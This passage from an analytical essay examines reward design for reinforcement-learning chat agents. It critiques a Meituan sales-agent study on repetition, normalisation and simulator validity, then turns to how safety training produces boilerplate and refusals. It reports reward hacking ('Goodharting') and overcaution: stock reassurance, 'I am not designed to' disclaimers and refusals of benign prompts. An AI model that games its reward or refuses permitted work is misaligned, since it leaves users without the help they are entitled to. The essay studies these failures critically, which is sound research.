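The variant barely differs from the starting model on most measures. Its conversion rate is 21.64%, compared with 22.23% for the starting model, its compliance is 60.09 compared with 59.11, and its identity detection rate is 10.34% compared with 10.59%. An agent that had learned almost nothing from its rewards would have produced similar results.

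Two measures moved by several points. Repeated openings rose from 52.30% to 57.41%, which fits a policy narrowing onto a few replies. Padding fell from 51.70% to 45.71%, the lowest rate of any agent trained on the sales data. That fits less well, because padding should have risen if the variant had learned to fall back on empty sympathy. Without a definition of padding, it's hard to say more.

*Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025), Meituan's technical report on its customer-service systems, describes traditional fine-tuned models as often repetitive and rigid. It lists "script repetition" as one of several recurring faults, in which the model keeps reusing earlier script content without solving the user's problem or calming the user down.

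Scoring replies one at a time could still explain why the repetition persisted. Nothing in the variant's reward penalized repetition, and the KL penalty, assuming the variant kept it, would have held the policy close to a model that already repeated itself. But saying that the reward failed to fix existing repetition, and may have made it slightly worse, is a weaker claim than the one Yang and colleagues make.

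### Was the variant compliant at all?

The variant's final compliance score also doesn't fit the term "pseudo-compliance" well. If the agent had become compliant but repetitive, its score should be high, but it is 60.09, about one point above the starting model and nearly seven below DuCA. Yang and colleagues don't explain how a curve that rose so quickly ended there.

The single-turn variant may have lost more compliance points than DuCA because its calls were longer. Penalty points add up over the whole conversation, so a longer call gives the agent more chances to lose compliance. Per turn, the two agents lost nearly the same amount. The variant lost 39.9 points over an average of 12.0 turns, or about 3.3 per turn, and DuCA lost 33.3 points over 9.9 turns, or about 3.4 per turn.

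This calculation is rough because it divides one average by another and assumes that violations build up evenly. If the training curve scored single replies, it would explain why the variant could look good in training and bad in the final test. But the starting model lost about 3.6 points per turn, so neither version had improved much on this measure.

### Two changes at once

Besides being trained one turn at a time, the single-turn variant differs from DuCA in its reward, which, as Yang and colleagues describe it, covers only compliance and conversion and omits the repetition check and preferred length. In the noodle-shop example, adding either the check or the sale bonus was enough to make concrete answers win. The variant had neither the check nor a reward for the whole call, so either omission could explain its repetition.

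To separate the effect of multi-turn training from that of the repetition check, Yang and colleagues would have needed to compare single-turn and multi-turn agents, each with and without the check, but they report only two of these four. They can rule out the separate rescaling of advantages as the source of the low repetition, because a multi-turn variant without it repeated itself even less, at 1.68%.

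Other sales research suggests that the check matters. In *One Model, Multiple Goals*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a ByteDance agent that phones Douyin app users to offer loan coupons. They scored one reply at a time, as in the single-turn variant, but their rewards penalised replies that duplicated the previous turn or reused wording from the last five. A language model rated the novelty of the agent's wording at 0.46 after fine-tuning and 0.95 after training with these rewards. Professional annotators also rated the trained agent best at avoiding redundancy.

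Two details make this less conclusive. The agent already had instructions not to repeat earlier responses or use pleasantries such as "If you have any questions, feel free to contact me." It also appears to have been tested on turns from recorded calls, where human salespeople had written the earlier replies, which wouldn't show how often it would repeat itself over a call of its own.

There is also evidence that training on whole conversations doesn't prevent repetition. In *IB-RL*, the ByteDance study of car sales by phone, the salesperson and the customer trained together over whole calls. When the researchers removed two measures meant to keep the training stable, the salesperson's reward began to fall after about 25 rounds, and its replies became repetitive templates. They stopped that run at round 39 of 90. In counselling, too, Baldo and colleagues found that multi-turn training alone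 did not prevent reward hacking.

The results for the rival methods in the Meituan study support the same conclusion, if those methods used the same simulator and rewards as DuCA. Yang and colleagues imply that they did but don't state it. GRPO and GDPO would then have trained agents on whole calls with a repetition check, and those agents still repeated themselves at rates of 15% to 17%. The rate for REINFORCE++ was 30%.

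Suh and colleagues compared the two kinds of training more cleanly, using general assistants and keeping the judges, scoring guide and algorithm the same. One assistant learned from single replies to recorded chats, and the others learned from whole conversations with different user simulators. On a benchmark of real user requests, the single-turn assistant beat all three assistants trained with a model that was only told to act as a user, winning 57% to 63% of comparisons. It did about as well as the assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages.

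On the benchmark, the assistant writes one reply to a fixed conversation, which favours single-turn training. In whole simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100 than the single-turn one. Suh and colleagues didn't measure repetition, but in their experiment the value of multi-turn training depended on how lifelike the simulated user was.

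### How much could be chance?

Yang and colleagues report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and don't give the number of test conversations. They write that DuCA "significantly outperforms" the other methods, but readers can't check this for the smaller differences.

By a rough calculation that treats test calls as independent, it takes about 5,700 calls per agent to tell conversion rates of 24.44% and 22.88% apart at the usual 95% level. The larger gap of 2.8 points between DuCA and its single-turn variant takes about 1,700. A 39-point difference in repetition would be detectable in a far smaller test. The variant's higher repetition is therefore very unlikely to be due to the choice of test calls, but its lower conversion rate might be. The calculation doesn't account for chance differences between training runs, and Yang and colleagues don't mention repeating any runs.

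Yang and colleagues also used language models as judges, both in training, to decide whether a customer intended to buy, and in the evaluation. If the judges shared a weakness, such as mistaking polite interest for an intention to buy, an agent could learn to exploit it in training and score higher in the evaluation as a result.

*IB-RL* went further on both points. It tested 500 customer profiles three times each and corrected its significance tests for multiple comparisons. Two annotators also judged 200 of the conversations without knowing which agent they were reading. Each agreed with the simulator's record of success or failure in 92% of cases.

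### How good was the simulated customer?

The Meituan results depend on a simulator that Yang and colleagues checked in three ways. The most impressive figure is a correlation of 0.9733 between conversion in the simulator and in real outbound calls, across "50 different product categories and persona initializations". They conclude that improvements in the simulator are highly likely to carry over to real sales.

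The correlation shows that products which sell well in real life also sell well in the simulator, but not that the simulator is reliable for comparing agents. If a simulated customer ignored the agent and bought each product at its usual rate, the correlation with real sales would be perfect, but the simulator would be useless for comparing agents. Yang and colleagues don't report the relevant test, which is whether the agents that sell more in the simulator also sell more to people.

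In the second check, a blind test, three senior sales experts read 250 snippets of dialogue, half from calls between people and half from calls between the agent and the simulator, and said whether each customer was human. When the customer was real, they were right 36% of the time, couldn't tell 12% of the time, and mistook the person for the simulator 52% of the time. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulator has captured how real customers talk.

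The paper gives no results for the simulated customers, so the test can't be interpreted. If the experts also labelled 52% of the simulated customers as simulated, they couldn't tell the two apart. But if they labelled 90% of them that way, they could often spot the simulator and also mistook many real customers for simulated ones.

GPT-4.1 rated how well customers played by the simulator and by human experts stuck to their persona and the context. The simulator averaged 4.897 out of 5 and the experts 4.885. These scores show that the simulator stays in character, but they don't measure whether it reacts to a bad reply as a shop owner would.

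Other simulators often fail at this. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with participants from four countries and found that the simulated users were more polite and asked more questions. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users also gave uniformly more positive feedback. If Meituan's simulated customers are also too patient, the table understates how much repetition hurts sales.

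Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the simulator on real data, and work by Suh and colleagues suggests that this helps. In Suh's study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator won 58% of comparisons against the untrained assistant. An assistant trained with a role-playing model won 51%, which is no better than chance.

Familiarity with the simulator may also explain some of DuCA's lead in conversion. DuCA practised whole calls with the simulator, while the single-turn variant did not, and the test calls apparently used the same simulator. *IB-RL* shows a large effect of this kind in a bargaining game, where one agent reached a deal in 89.7% of games with the partner it had trained against, but in only 59.6% with a different model.

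Li, Xiang and colleagues ran a 14-day live trial in a campaign that reached 3.1 million users. Their agent raised overall conversion by 16.53% in relative terms over a scripted system that picked its lines from fixed dialogue branches, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of repetition either. Yang and colleagues report no live comparison between their agents, though one would settle much of this.

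## Why did the least repetitive version of the sales agent not persuade best?

Yang and colleagues also trained a version of their agent by having it practise whole calls, as in the full method (DuCA), but they rescaled the turn-level and session-level advantages together instead of separately. This version repeated itself less than any other agent trained on the sales data. DuCA repeated itself slightly more but did slightly better with the simulated customers.

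| Measure | Rescaled separately (DuCA) | Rescaled together |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-turn repetition (%) | 4.20 | 1.87 |
| Inter-turn repetition (%) | 2.71 | 1.68 |
| Repeated openings (%) | 34.44 | 36.64 |
| Padding (%) | 49.21 | 52.49 |
| Identity detection (%) | 6.11 | 7.35 |
| Positive attitude transfer (%) | 44.61 | 43.83 |
| Conversion (%) | 24.44 | 24.13 |
| Compliance | 66.72 | 64.09 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the jointly rescaled agent settled on a "safe" but rigid policy that produced robotic replies and failed to persuade. "Safe" here means unlikely to be penalized in training. It does not mean compliant, since this agent lost more compliance points than DuCA.

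### How large is the gap in persuasion?

The gap in conversion is 0.31 percentage points, or about three sales in every thousand calls. The gap is 0.78 points in attitude transfer and 1.24 points in identity detection, the latter about a fifth of DuCA's rate. Yang and colleagues give no uncertainty for any of these figures. By the same rough calculation as for the single-turn variant, and counting each call once, a test would need about 147,000 calls per agent to tell the two conversion rates apart, about 31,000 for attitude transfer and about 3,100 for identity detection. A test of ordinary size could establish only the identity detection gap.

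Testing both agents on the same simulated customers and comparing the results customer by customer would lower these numbers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such paired comparisons for language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can reveal differences several times smaller. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they paired their test calls.

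Even a very large test would compare only two particular agents, and training again with the same method would produce a different agent. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents that do machine-learning work, three runs of one reinforcement learning method from the same starting model succeeded on 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% of tasks, a standard deviation of 1 point. If conversion in the sales study varied as much between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, more than four times the reported gap. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward schemes over three runs each and found more variation between runs than between schemes. Under one scheme, the measured effect changed sign between runs.

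The result may also depend on when training stopped. Yang and colleagues report that the jointly rescaled agent kept pace with DuCA at first but fluctuated more, and fell from its peak conversion rate after step 60. Training lasted 70 steps according to one passage and 80 according to another, so the reported gap may depend on the last few steps.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study that compares a sales agent with human staff, accepts a relative shortfall in conversion of up to 10% because the agent is much cheaper. The shortfall here is 1.3%, which is small by commercial standards. If the difference is real, though, a company would have no reason to accept it, because two versions of one agent cost about the same to run.

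The jointly rescaled agent still persuaded customers fairly well. Its conversion rate was the second highest in the study, more than a point above GRPO's. If the identity measure records how often customers identified an agent as a machine, they did so less often with this agent than with any other trained agent except DuCA. Its attitude transfer rate was 43.83%, almost the same as the single-turn variant's 43.84%, although the single-turn variant's rate of inter-turn repetition was about 25 times as high. Either repetition hardly affects customers' attitudes in this simulator, or the attitude measure doesn't pick up the effect.

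Perhaps too little repetition was left for its removal to matter. If the inter-turn rate counts replies, DuCA repeated itself about once every four calls and the jointly rescaled agent about once every six. A customer who gets one call would hardly notice the difference. Other qualities of a reply can matter more for sales, or not at all. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) examined 60 human sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking platform and found that quality scores differed greatly in how closely they tracked purchases.

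### What separate normalisation changes

Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two agents to normalisation, their term for this rescaling. Suppose for simplicity that both kinds of advantage already average zero and are uncorrelated. The standard deviation of their sum is then

$$\sigma_{\text{sum}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{turn}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{session}}^2}.$$

Joint normalisation divides the sum of the advantages by this number:

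$$A_{\text{joint}} = \frac{A_{\text{turn}} + A_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}} \cdot \frac{A_{\text{turn}}}{\sigma_{\text{turn}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{sum}}} \cdot \frac{A_{\text{session}}}{\sigma_{\text{session}}}.$$

On the right, $A_{\text{turn}}/\sigma_{\text{turn}}$ and $A_{\text{session}}/\sigma_{\text{session}}$ both have a standard deviation of 1, so the factors in front of them act as weights. The signal with the larger spread gets the larger weight. Separate normalisation, as in DuCA, sets both weights to 1.

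*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for large samples. When uncorrelated rewards are summed and normalised together, each reward's correlation with the final advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total. The imbalance is already present in the raw sum, and joint normalisation doesn't correct it because dividing both signals by the same number leaves their ratio unchanged.

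An invented example compares how much the two rewards vary. Suppose nine replies in ten get a turn-level reward of 0.8 and the tenth gets the penalty of -2.0. The average is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.84. Suppose also that 24% of calls end in a sale and that the session-level reward consists only of the sale bonus. Its standard deviation is then 0.43 times the bonus.

One reply to the noodle-shop owner repeats an earlier sentence and gets -2.0, but the owner buys anyway. Another uses new wording and gets 0.8, but the owner doesn't buy. If the expected reward for both replies is the average reward, the advantages are as follows.

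| Normalisation | Turn-level weight | Session-level weight | Repeated sentence, sale | New wording, no sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, bonus of 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | -1.87 | +0.04 |
| Joint, bonus of 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | +1.48 | -0.53 |
| Separate, any bonus | 1 | 1 | -1.22 | -0.23 |

With a bonus of 1, training strongly discourages the repeated sentence and very slightly encourages the new wording, even though the new wording sold nothing. An agent trained this way would stop repeating itself without learning much about selling. With a bonus of 20, training encourages the repeated sentence because the call ended in a sale. Separate normalisation gives the same result for every size of bonus, and in this example it discourages both replies.

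### Which reward drowned the other?

Yang and colleagues don't report the size of their sale bonus, and they describe the imbalance in both directions. In the abstract and the derivation, they say large session-level rewards overwhelm the turn-level signal. If so, the agent should ignore the repetition check and keep repeating itself, but the jointly rescaled agent did the opposite.

In discussing the jointly rescaled agent's results, Yang and colleagues argue instead that steady turn-level rewards dilute the session-level signal. This explanation fits the results better, because the agent did better than DuCA on both repetition measures and slightly worse on both parts of the session-level reward, conversion and compliance. But they also describe the session-level signal as "high-variance", and joint normalisation gives more weight to the signal with more variance. Their second explanation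 therefore holds only if the session-level signal has fairly low variance, which contradicts the assumption behind their derivation.

Turn-level rewards could still outweigh a fairly large bonus by adding up over a call. With the settings in the paper's appendix, a reply's turn-level advantage includes the rewards for all later replies as well as its own. For the first reply in a ten-turn call, if the scores vary independently, this multiplies the spread by $\sqrt{10}$, from 0.84 to about 2.7. The session-level signal would then have the larger weight only if the sale bonus exceeded about 6. (The main text gives different settings, which count later replies less.)

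A large session-level signal would not necessarily teach the agent to sell, either. DuCA's calls averaged 33 penalty points for violations. Suppose these points varied between calls with a standard deviation of 20, each point subtracted 1 from the reward, and a sale added 10. The sale would then have a weight of only 0.21 within the session-level reward. DuCA doesn't correct this imbalance, because it combines the sale reward and the violation penalties before normalising. Even an agent trained with the full method could therefore have learned more about avoiding forbidden phrases than about selling.

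Other experiments confirm that when training adds rewards together, one can outweigh another. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote only simple English. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge model rated its output above the untrained model's in only 35.6% of cases, compared with 68.8% when each reward was normalised separately.

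A small, frequent reward can also dominate training. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on simulated household tasks that earned 10 points for success and at most 0.1 points in total for predicting what they would see next. When every attempt in a group failed, the prediction reward was one of the few things that still differed between attempts, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation scaled those small differences up to a full-strength training signal. Agents that kept this reward throughout training learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Removing only the division brought performance back to the level of agents without the prediction reward. An agent that keeps its surroundings predictable and leaves its task undone is fairly close to what Yang and colleagues mean by safe but rigid.

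At a conversion rate of 24%, about a third of groups of four sales calls would contain no sale. But if the jointly rescaled agent normalised over a whole batch, this mechanism applies less directly to it than to GRPO, because a large batch almost always contains some sales.

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) offers weaker support. An agent trained with sparse rewards succeeded on 68% of tasks, and one trained with dense rewards succeeded on 54%. The study attributes only a quarter of that gap to dense rewards directing learning towards turns that made little difference, and most of the rest to different learning rates.

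### How could varied replies still be rigid?

If turn-level rewards did dominate, the agent would have learned mainly to increase those rewards, none of which depends on the customer's objection. It could then keep varying its wording without ever addressing the commission.

The length reward could also encourage padding. "The commission on delivery orders is 18%" is about ten tokens long. If the width of the reward curve were 10, this answer would score 0.14, and adding 20 tokens of courtesy would raise its score to 1.0. The jointly rescaled agent had a higher padding rate than DuCA, 52.49% against 49.21%. If the length reward explains this difference, the jointly rescaled agent's replies should cluster more closely around 30 tokens than DuCA's, but Yang and colleagues don't report reply lengths.

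The explanation also depends on whether the "or" in the printed rule on repetition and script-copying is a mistake. If the rule should say "and", a reply would have to pass both tests to avoid the penalty.

| Reply | Penalty with "or" | Penalty with "and" |
|---|---|---|
| New wording, unlike the script | No | No |
| New wording, close to the script | No | Yes |
| Repeated wording, unlike the script | No | Yes |
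| Repeated wording, close to the script | Yes | Yes |

With "or", the turn-level reward hardly discourages repetition, so its dominance would poorly explain a repetition rate of 1.68%. Something else would have to discourage repetition, perhaps simulated customers who bought less when the agent repeated itself. That effect would be part of the session-level signal, which joint normalisation supposedly weakened.

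The printed rule might still have reduced repetition if the starting model mostly repeated lines from the script, because those repeats would fail both tests. But the agent could avoid the penalty either by varying its replies or by moving away from the script, and only varying its replies reduces repetition.

With "and", the turn-level reward directly discourages repetition, and the explanation makes much more sense. The check would also penalise even a single use of a script line, including when it was the right answer to the owner's question. An agent trained with a strong turn-level reward would then avoid approved wording, which may be the least likely to contain a false promise. That could help explain its lower compliance score, although Yang and colleagues don't report how often either agent used the script.

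### GDPO also normalises rewards separately

Separate normalisation alone does not seem to explain DuCA's results. GDPO also normalises each reward before adding them, but in the sales study it had a lower conversion rate than DuCA and far more inter-turn repetition, despite a higher compliance score.

The paper that introduced the method, *GDPO*, compares it with GRPO using an example with two attempts at a task and two yes-or-no rewards. One attempt earns neither reward, and the other earns either one or both. GRPO gives the better attempt an advantage of 0.71 in both cases. GDPO gives it 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both, before a final normalisation over the batch. In tool-use experiments, averaged over five runs, replacing GRPO with GDPO raised a small model's accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%.

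But separate normalisation didn't stop models from favouring the easier reward. In the same paper's maths experiments, a model trained to give correct and short answers earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness at first declined. In a related experiment, halving the weight of the length reward made little difference. If avoiding violations is easier than making a sale, the same tendency would give GDPO high compliance and low conversion. Yang and colleagues blame "unconstrained objective competition" for the low conversion but don't test this.

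Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, identify a more specific cause. Under GDPO, a reward only affects learning in groups where some attempts score higher on it than others. If each of $G$ calls ends in a sale with probability $p$, the chance that a group contains both sales and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

With groups of four and a conversion rate of 24%, 66% of groups would contain both a sale and a failed sale. For a sceptical customer who buys only 5% of the time, 19% would. Violation points can take many values, so they would differ within nearly every group, and compliance would have more total influence on training than conversion. This explanation holds only if Yang and colleagues gave GDPO the sale and the violations as separate rewards, which they don't specify.

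Zheng and colleagues gave extra weight to rewards that seldom varied within a group. With this weighting, a model learning to format its tool calls reached a reward of 0.8 by step 14 or 15, compared with step 19 with GDPO.

Separate normalisation can also fail. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes four attempts to normalise five rewards separately for an agent that searched for information over several turns. None did better than an earlier agent trained on one combined reward. Verma attributes this to the rewards being related. Thorough searches gave better answers but cost more, so the normalised rewards partly cancelled each other out. A sales agent could face a similar conflict, because concrete answers may win sales but also risk false promises. Verma's comparison is imperfect, though, because one attempt was unstable or crashed and another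 ran out of memory.

The sales study's own repetition rates suggest that normalisation was a minor influence:

| Inter-turn repetition | Rewards normalised together | Rewards normalised separately |
|---|---|---|
| DuCA and its jointly rescaled variant | 1.68% | 2.71% |
| Rival methods | 15.29% (GRPO), 30.17% (REINFORCE++) | 17.22% (GDPO) |

Within each row, separate normalisation makes no consistent difference, but the gap between the rows is at least 13 points in both columns. Something else in DuCA's set-up probably caused most of that gap. One candidate is the part of the model that predicts the reward at each turn, which the three rival methods lack in their standard forms.

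Even this is uncertain, because Yang and colleagues label the jointly rescaled variant "rpp_baseline". The label may mean "REINFORCE++ with baseline", a method from *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) that subtracts the average reward of a group of samples, then normalises over the whole batch, and doesn't predict rewards. If so, the variant differed from DuCA in more than its normalisation, and reward prediction can't explain why it hardly repeated itself. Its main difference from ordinary REINFORCE++ would be the subtraction of the group average, which would then have to account for a fall in repetition from 30.17% to 1.68%.

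## How do safety rewards and penalties produce stock phrases?

General-purpose assistants can also settle on stock phrases when developers reward them for being harmless. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that models trained for too long could be overly harsh with hostile prompts, or add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly rejected the idea and called racism unjust. It then added reassurance that the question didn't call for, telling the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offering to listen if they wanted to talk more.

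### How a kind sentence became boilerplate

Bai and colleagues wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful replies. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, gave it about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, and had it criticise each reply according to a written principle and then rewrite it. Supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten replies produced the starting policy.

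For reinforcement learning, this policy wrote two replies to each prompt. A second language model judged which reply better met one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Under one of these principles, the better reply is the less harmful one, which "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Bai and colleagues then trained a reward model on these judgements and on human judgements of helpfulness.

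Bai and colleagues don't say why boilerplate such as telling users they are valued scored well, but the set-up suggests a reason. If two replies both reject racism and neither is harmful, the judge has to choose on a smaller difference. It may prefer the one that also tells the user they are valued, since a polite and friendly person might well add that sentence. The same goes for a prompt about terrorism or about hacking a neighbour's wifi. If the sentence helps a little on nearly every hostile prompt and rarely lowers the score, a policy gets more reward by always including it. Bai and colleagues call the result "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

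How much the sentence earns depends on how the developers record the judge's preference. If the label gives reply A a probability $p$ of being the better one, a reward model that fits the label exactly gives A a lead of

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If a judge prefers the kinder reply with 55% probability, that reply's reward score needs to be only 0.20 higher than the other's. But if the developers round 55% up to 100%, no finite lead is large enough, so the reward model keeps widening the gap for as long as training allows.

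Bai and colleagues found that unrounded labels worked much better than rounded ones. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its preferences were nearly always close to 0 or 100%, so the team limited the labels to 20–80%, and then to 40–60%, which worked better still. By the formula above, the 80% limit caps the lead at 1.39, and the 60% limit caps it at 0.41.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also describes rewriting some of the principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive replies, and reports that using all 16 principles gave more robust scores than using one. These changes were assessed mostly by reading samples, and the paper gives no count of how often the boilerplate appeared before or after. Weakening the judge's preference for replies with the stock reassurance would slow the drift towards it, but those replies would still score slightly higher. Of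 these changes, rewriting the principles is the most likely to make the judge prefer replies without it.

### "I am not designed to ..."

A year later, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, tested whether a constitution that says roughly "do what's best for humanity" could replace a long list of principles. For one version of their model, they trained the reward model without helpfulness data. This version often began its replies with "I am not designed to ..." or "I am not qualified to ...", which they regard as a sign of over-training. They print its replies, at five points in training, to a user who asks whether it would choose immortality or limitless power.

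| Training steps | Reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Chooses immortality, which would leave time to gain knowledge and perhaps power as well |
| 100 | Chooses immortality again, but warns that limitless power could be dangerous and that both are fantasy |
| 250 | Is "not able to answer questions about preferences" and leaves them to humans |
| 400 | Declines to choose, and refers the user to family, friends, doctors, lawyers and counsellors |
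| 500 | Is "not designed to provide advice" on such questions, and offers mental health resources |

The model's replies to a question about being invisible for a day in a high school changed in a similar way. At the start, it suggested pulling pranks and stealing food from the cafeteria. By step 400, it replied that it was "not designed to answer questions about being invisible", and at step 500 it offered to look up support hotlines.

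Because these late replies name their topics, a measure based on mutual information would rate them well, although they answer nothing.

Kundu and colleagues suspect the missing helpfulness data was the main cause. A version trained with that data still gave more nuanced replies after 500 steps. They call the version without it "reasonably good" at step 250, but several of its printed replies from that step already begin with "I am not designed to". Those replies answer questions about the model's own goals and identity, where a disclaimer is more fitting than in a conversation about a high school.

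### Why one refusal can fit every risky prompt

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes earlier Anthropic models that gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Other replies were just "I can't answer that". According to Bai and colleagues, after an objectionable question the assistant could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation, even if the user had moved on.

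The 2022 paper explains that a refusal probably earns a very good score on any hostile prompt. The policy therefore only has to learn to recognise risky prompts, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Anthropic's data collection added to the problem because crowdworkers chose the *more harmful* of two replies. The data showed what to avoid but gave little guidance on how to write an excellent reply, such as one that explains the danger and talks the user out of the plan. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help partly solved the problem.

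The incentive is clearest when a reply to a risky prompt scores 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't, because a policy that always refuses then earns the maximum reward. Once every reply in a sampled group is scored as safe, all their advantages are zero, so nothing pushes the policy from a bare refusal towards a thoughtful one.

Suppose the owner of the noodle shop asks a general assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A plain warning could prevent an accident, but a very detailed answer could help someone make a toxic gas. In this invented example, safety and helpfulness are each scored from 0 to 1, and the safety check wrongly marks the plain warning as unsafe 5% of the time.

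| Reply | Average safety | Helpfulness | Average reward for safety alone | Average reward for safety × helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 1.00 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that points to the product labels | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Plain warning about what not to mix | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Instructions for making the gas | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The bare refusal never fails the safety check, so it scores higher than the warning when only safety counts. If the reward multiplies safety by helpfulness, the warning scores much higher, and it would keep its lead until it failed the check about 56% of the time. Adding the two scores would be riskier, because a fully helpful but dangerous reply would get the same reward as a safe but useless one.

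### OpenAI's alternative to refusal training

OpenAI used a reward of this kind to train GPT-5. In the method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, the reward for reply $i$ is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i.$$

The safety score $s_i$ falls from 1 to 0 as violations of OpenAI's content policy become more severe. The helpfulness score $h_i$ is high if the reply does what the user asked or helps in another way, such as by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer alternative.

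OpenAI previously trained its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse, which made them too sensitive to the wording of a request. Its o3 model fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks from a distance, but replied "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" to a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

Yuan and colleagues tested the new method by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. On malicious prompts, the model trained with the new method was about as safe as the other, and its safe replies scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. On prompts that could have a legitimate or harmful purpose, it was safer and slightly more helpful.

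The helpfulness scale gives a hard refusal the lowest score by definition, so a model that learned to suggest alternatives was bound to score higher on malicious prompts. Human reviewers, who did not use that scale, also preferred the model trained with the new method. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of its replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

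OpenAI's released models differed in the same direction. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, automatic graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 is also more capable and had different training data, so not all of this improvement comes from the reward.

Yuan and colleagues didn't measure repetition. Their formula discourages bare refusals, but because it scores each reply on its own, it doesn't discourage standard polite ones. A model that ended every refusal with the same suggestions could still score well wherever they were relevant.

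### Stock refusals in recent models

Refusals that give no reason seem to be less common in newer models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models released between 2024 and early 2026. Overall, 23% of refusals gave no reason, compared with 92% for GPT-4o, one of the older models, whose refusals often followed a template. Most newer models gave a reason, usually an ethical one. Models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in early 2024 apologised in over 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 this had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

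Refusals that give a reason can still be formulaic. In 55% of refusals, the models offered to change the subject or help with something else. When a user asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused and encouraged them to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. This is much more appropriate than suggesting therapy to anyone who is displeased, but Li and colleagues point out that it still implies that the user may be ill. Their category for expressions of concern doesn't distinguish genuine attention to the user's situation from stock phrases. They also sent only single prompts, so their results can't show whether a model repeats its refusal when the user objects.

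Li and colleagues used harmful prompts, so the models were mostly right to refuse. Other tests look for over-refusal, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) defines as the rejection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Stronger safety training can make over-refusal more common. Current models rarely over-refuse on older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer test with harder prompts.

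Some refusals, however, come from outside the policy. Lambert notes that many chat applications have separate filters that intercept prompts before they reach the model. Across 7,664 prompts, most of them benign, such a filter blocked 794 before they reached Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 790. Changing the rewards used to train the policy would not affect the 794 that the filter blocked.

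In biology, needless refusals can be much more frequent. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused benign research prompts in 91.7% of trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. The benchmark had only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so one prompt can change these rates by eight percentage points. In the same benchmark, Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of all prompts with the standard framing but 86.7% with another. Reward training may have made Nova Pro capable of such refusals, but the framing determined how often they appeared.

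### When penalties add up

Developers often penalise a model's bad habits, as Baldo and colleagues do with faults they discover during training. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe what can go wrong when such penalties accumulate. They trained a small language model to write social media posts about news articles. A post typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8 for resembling earlier posts that had done well on Bluesky. It lost points if it echoed the prompt, was too similar to other posts in its batch, repeated phrases, contained obvious patterns or was empty.

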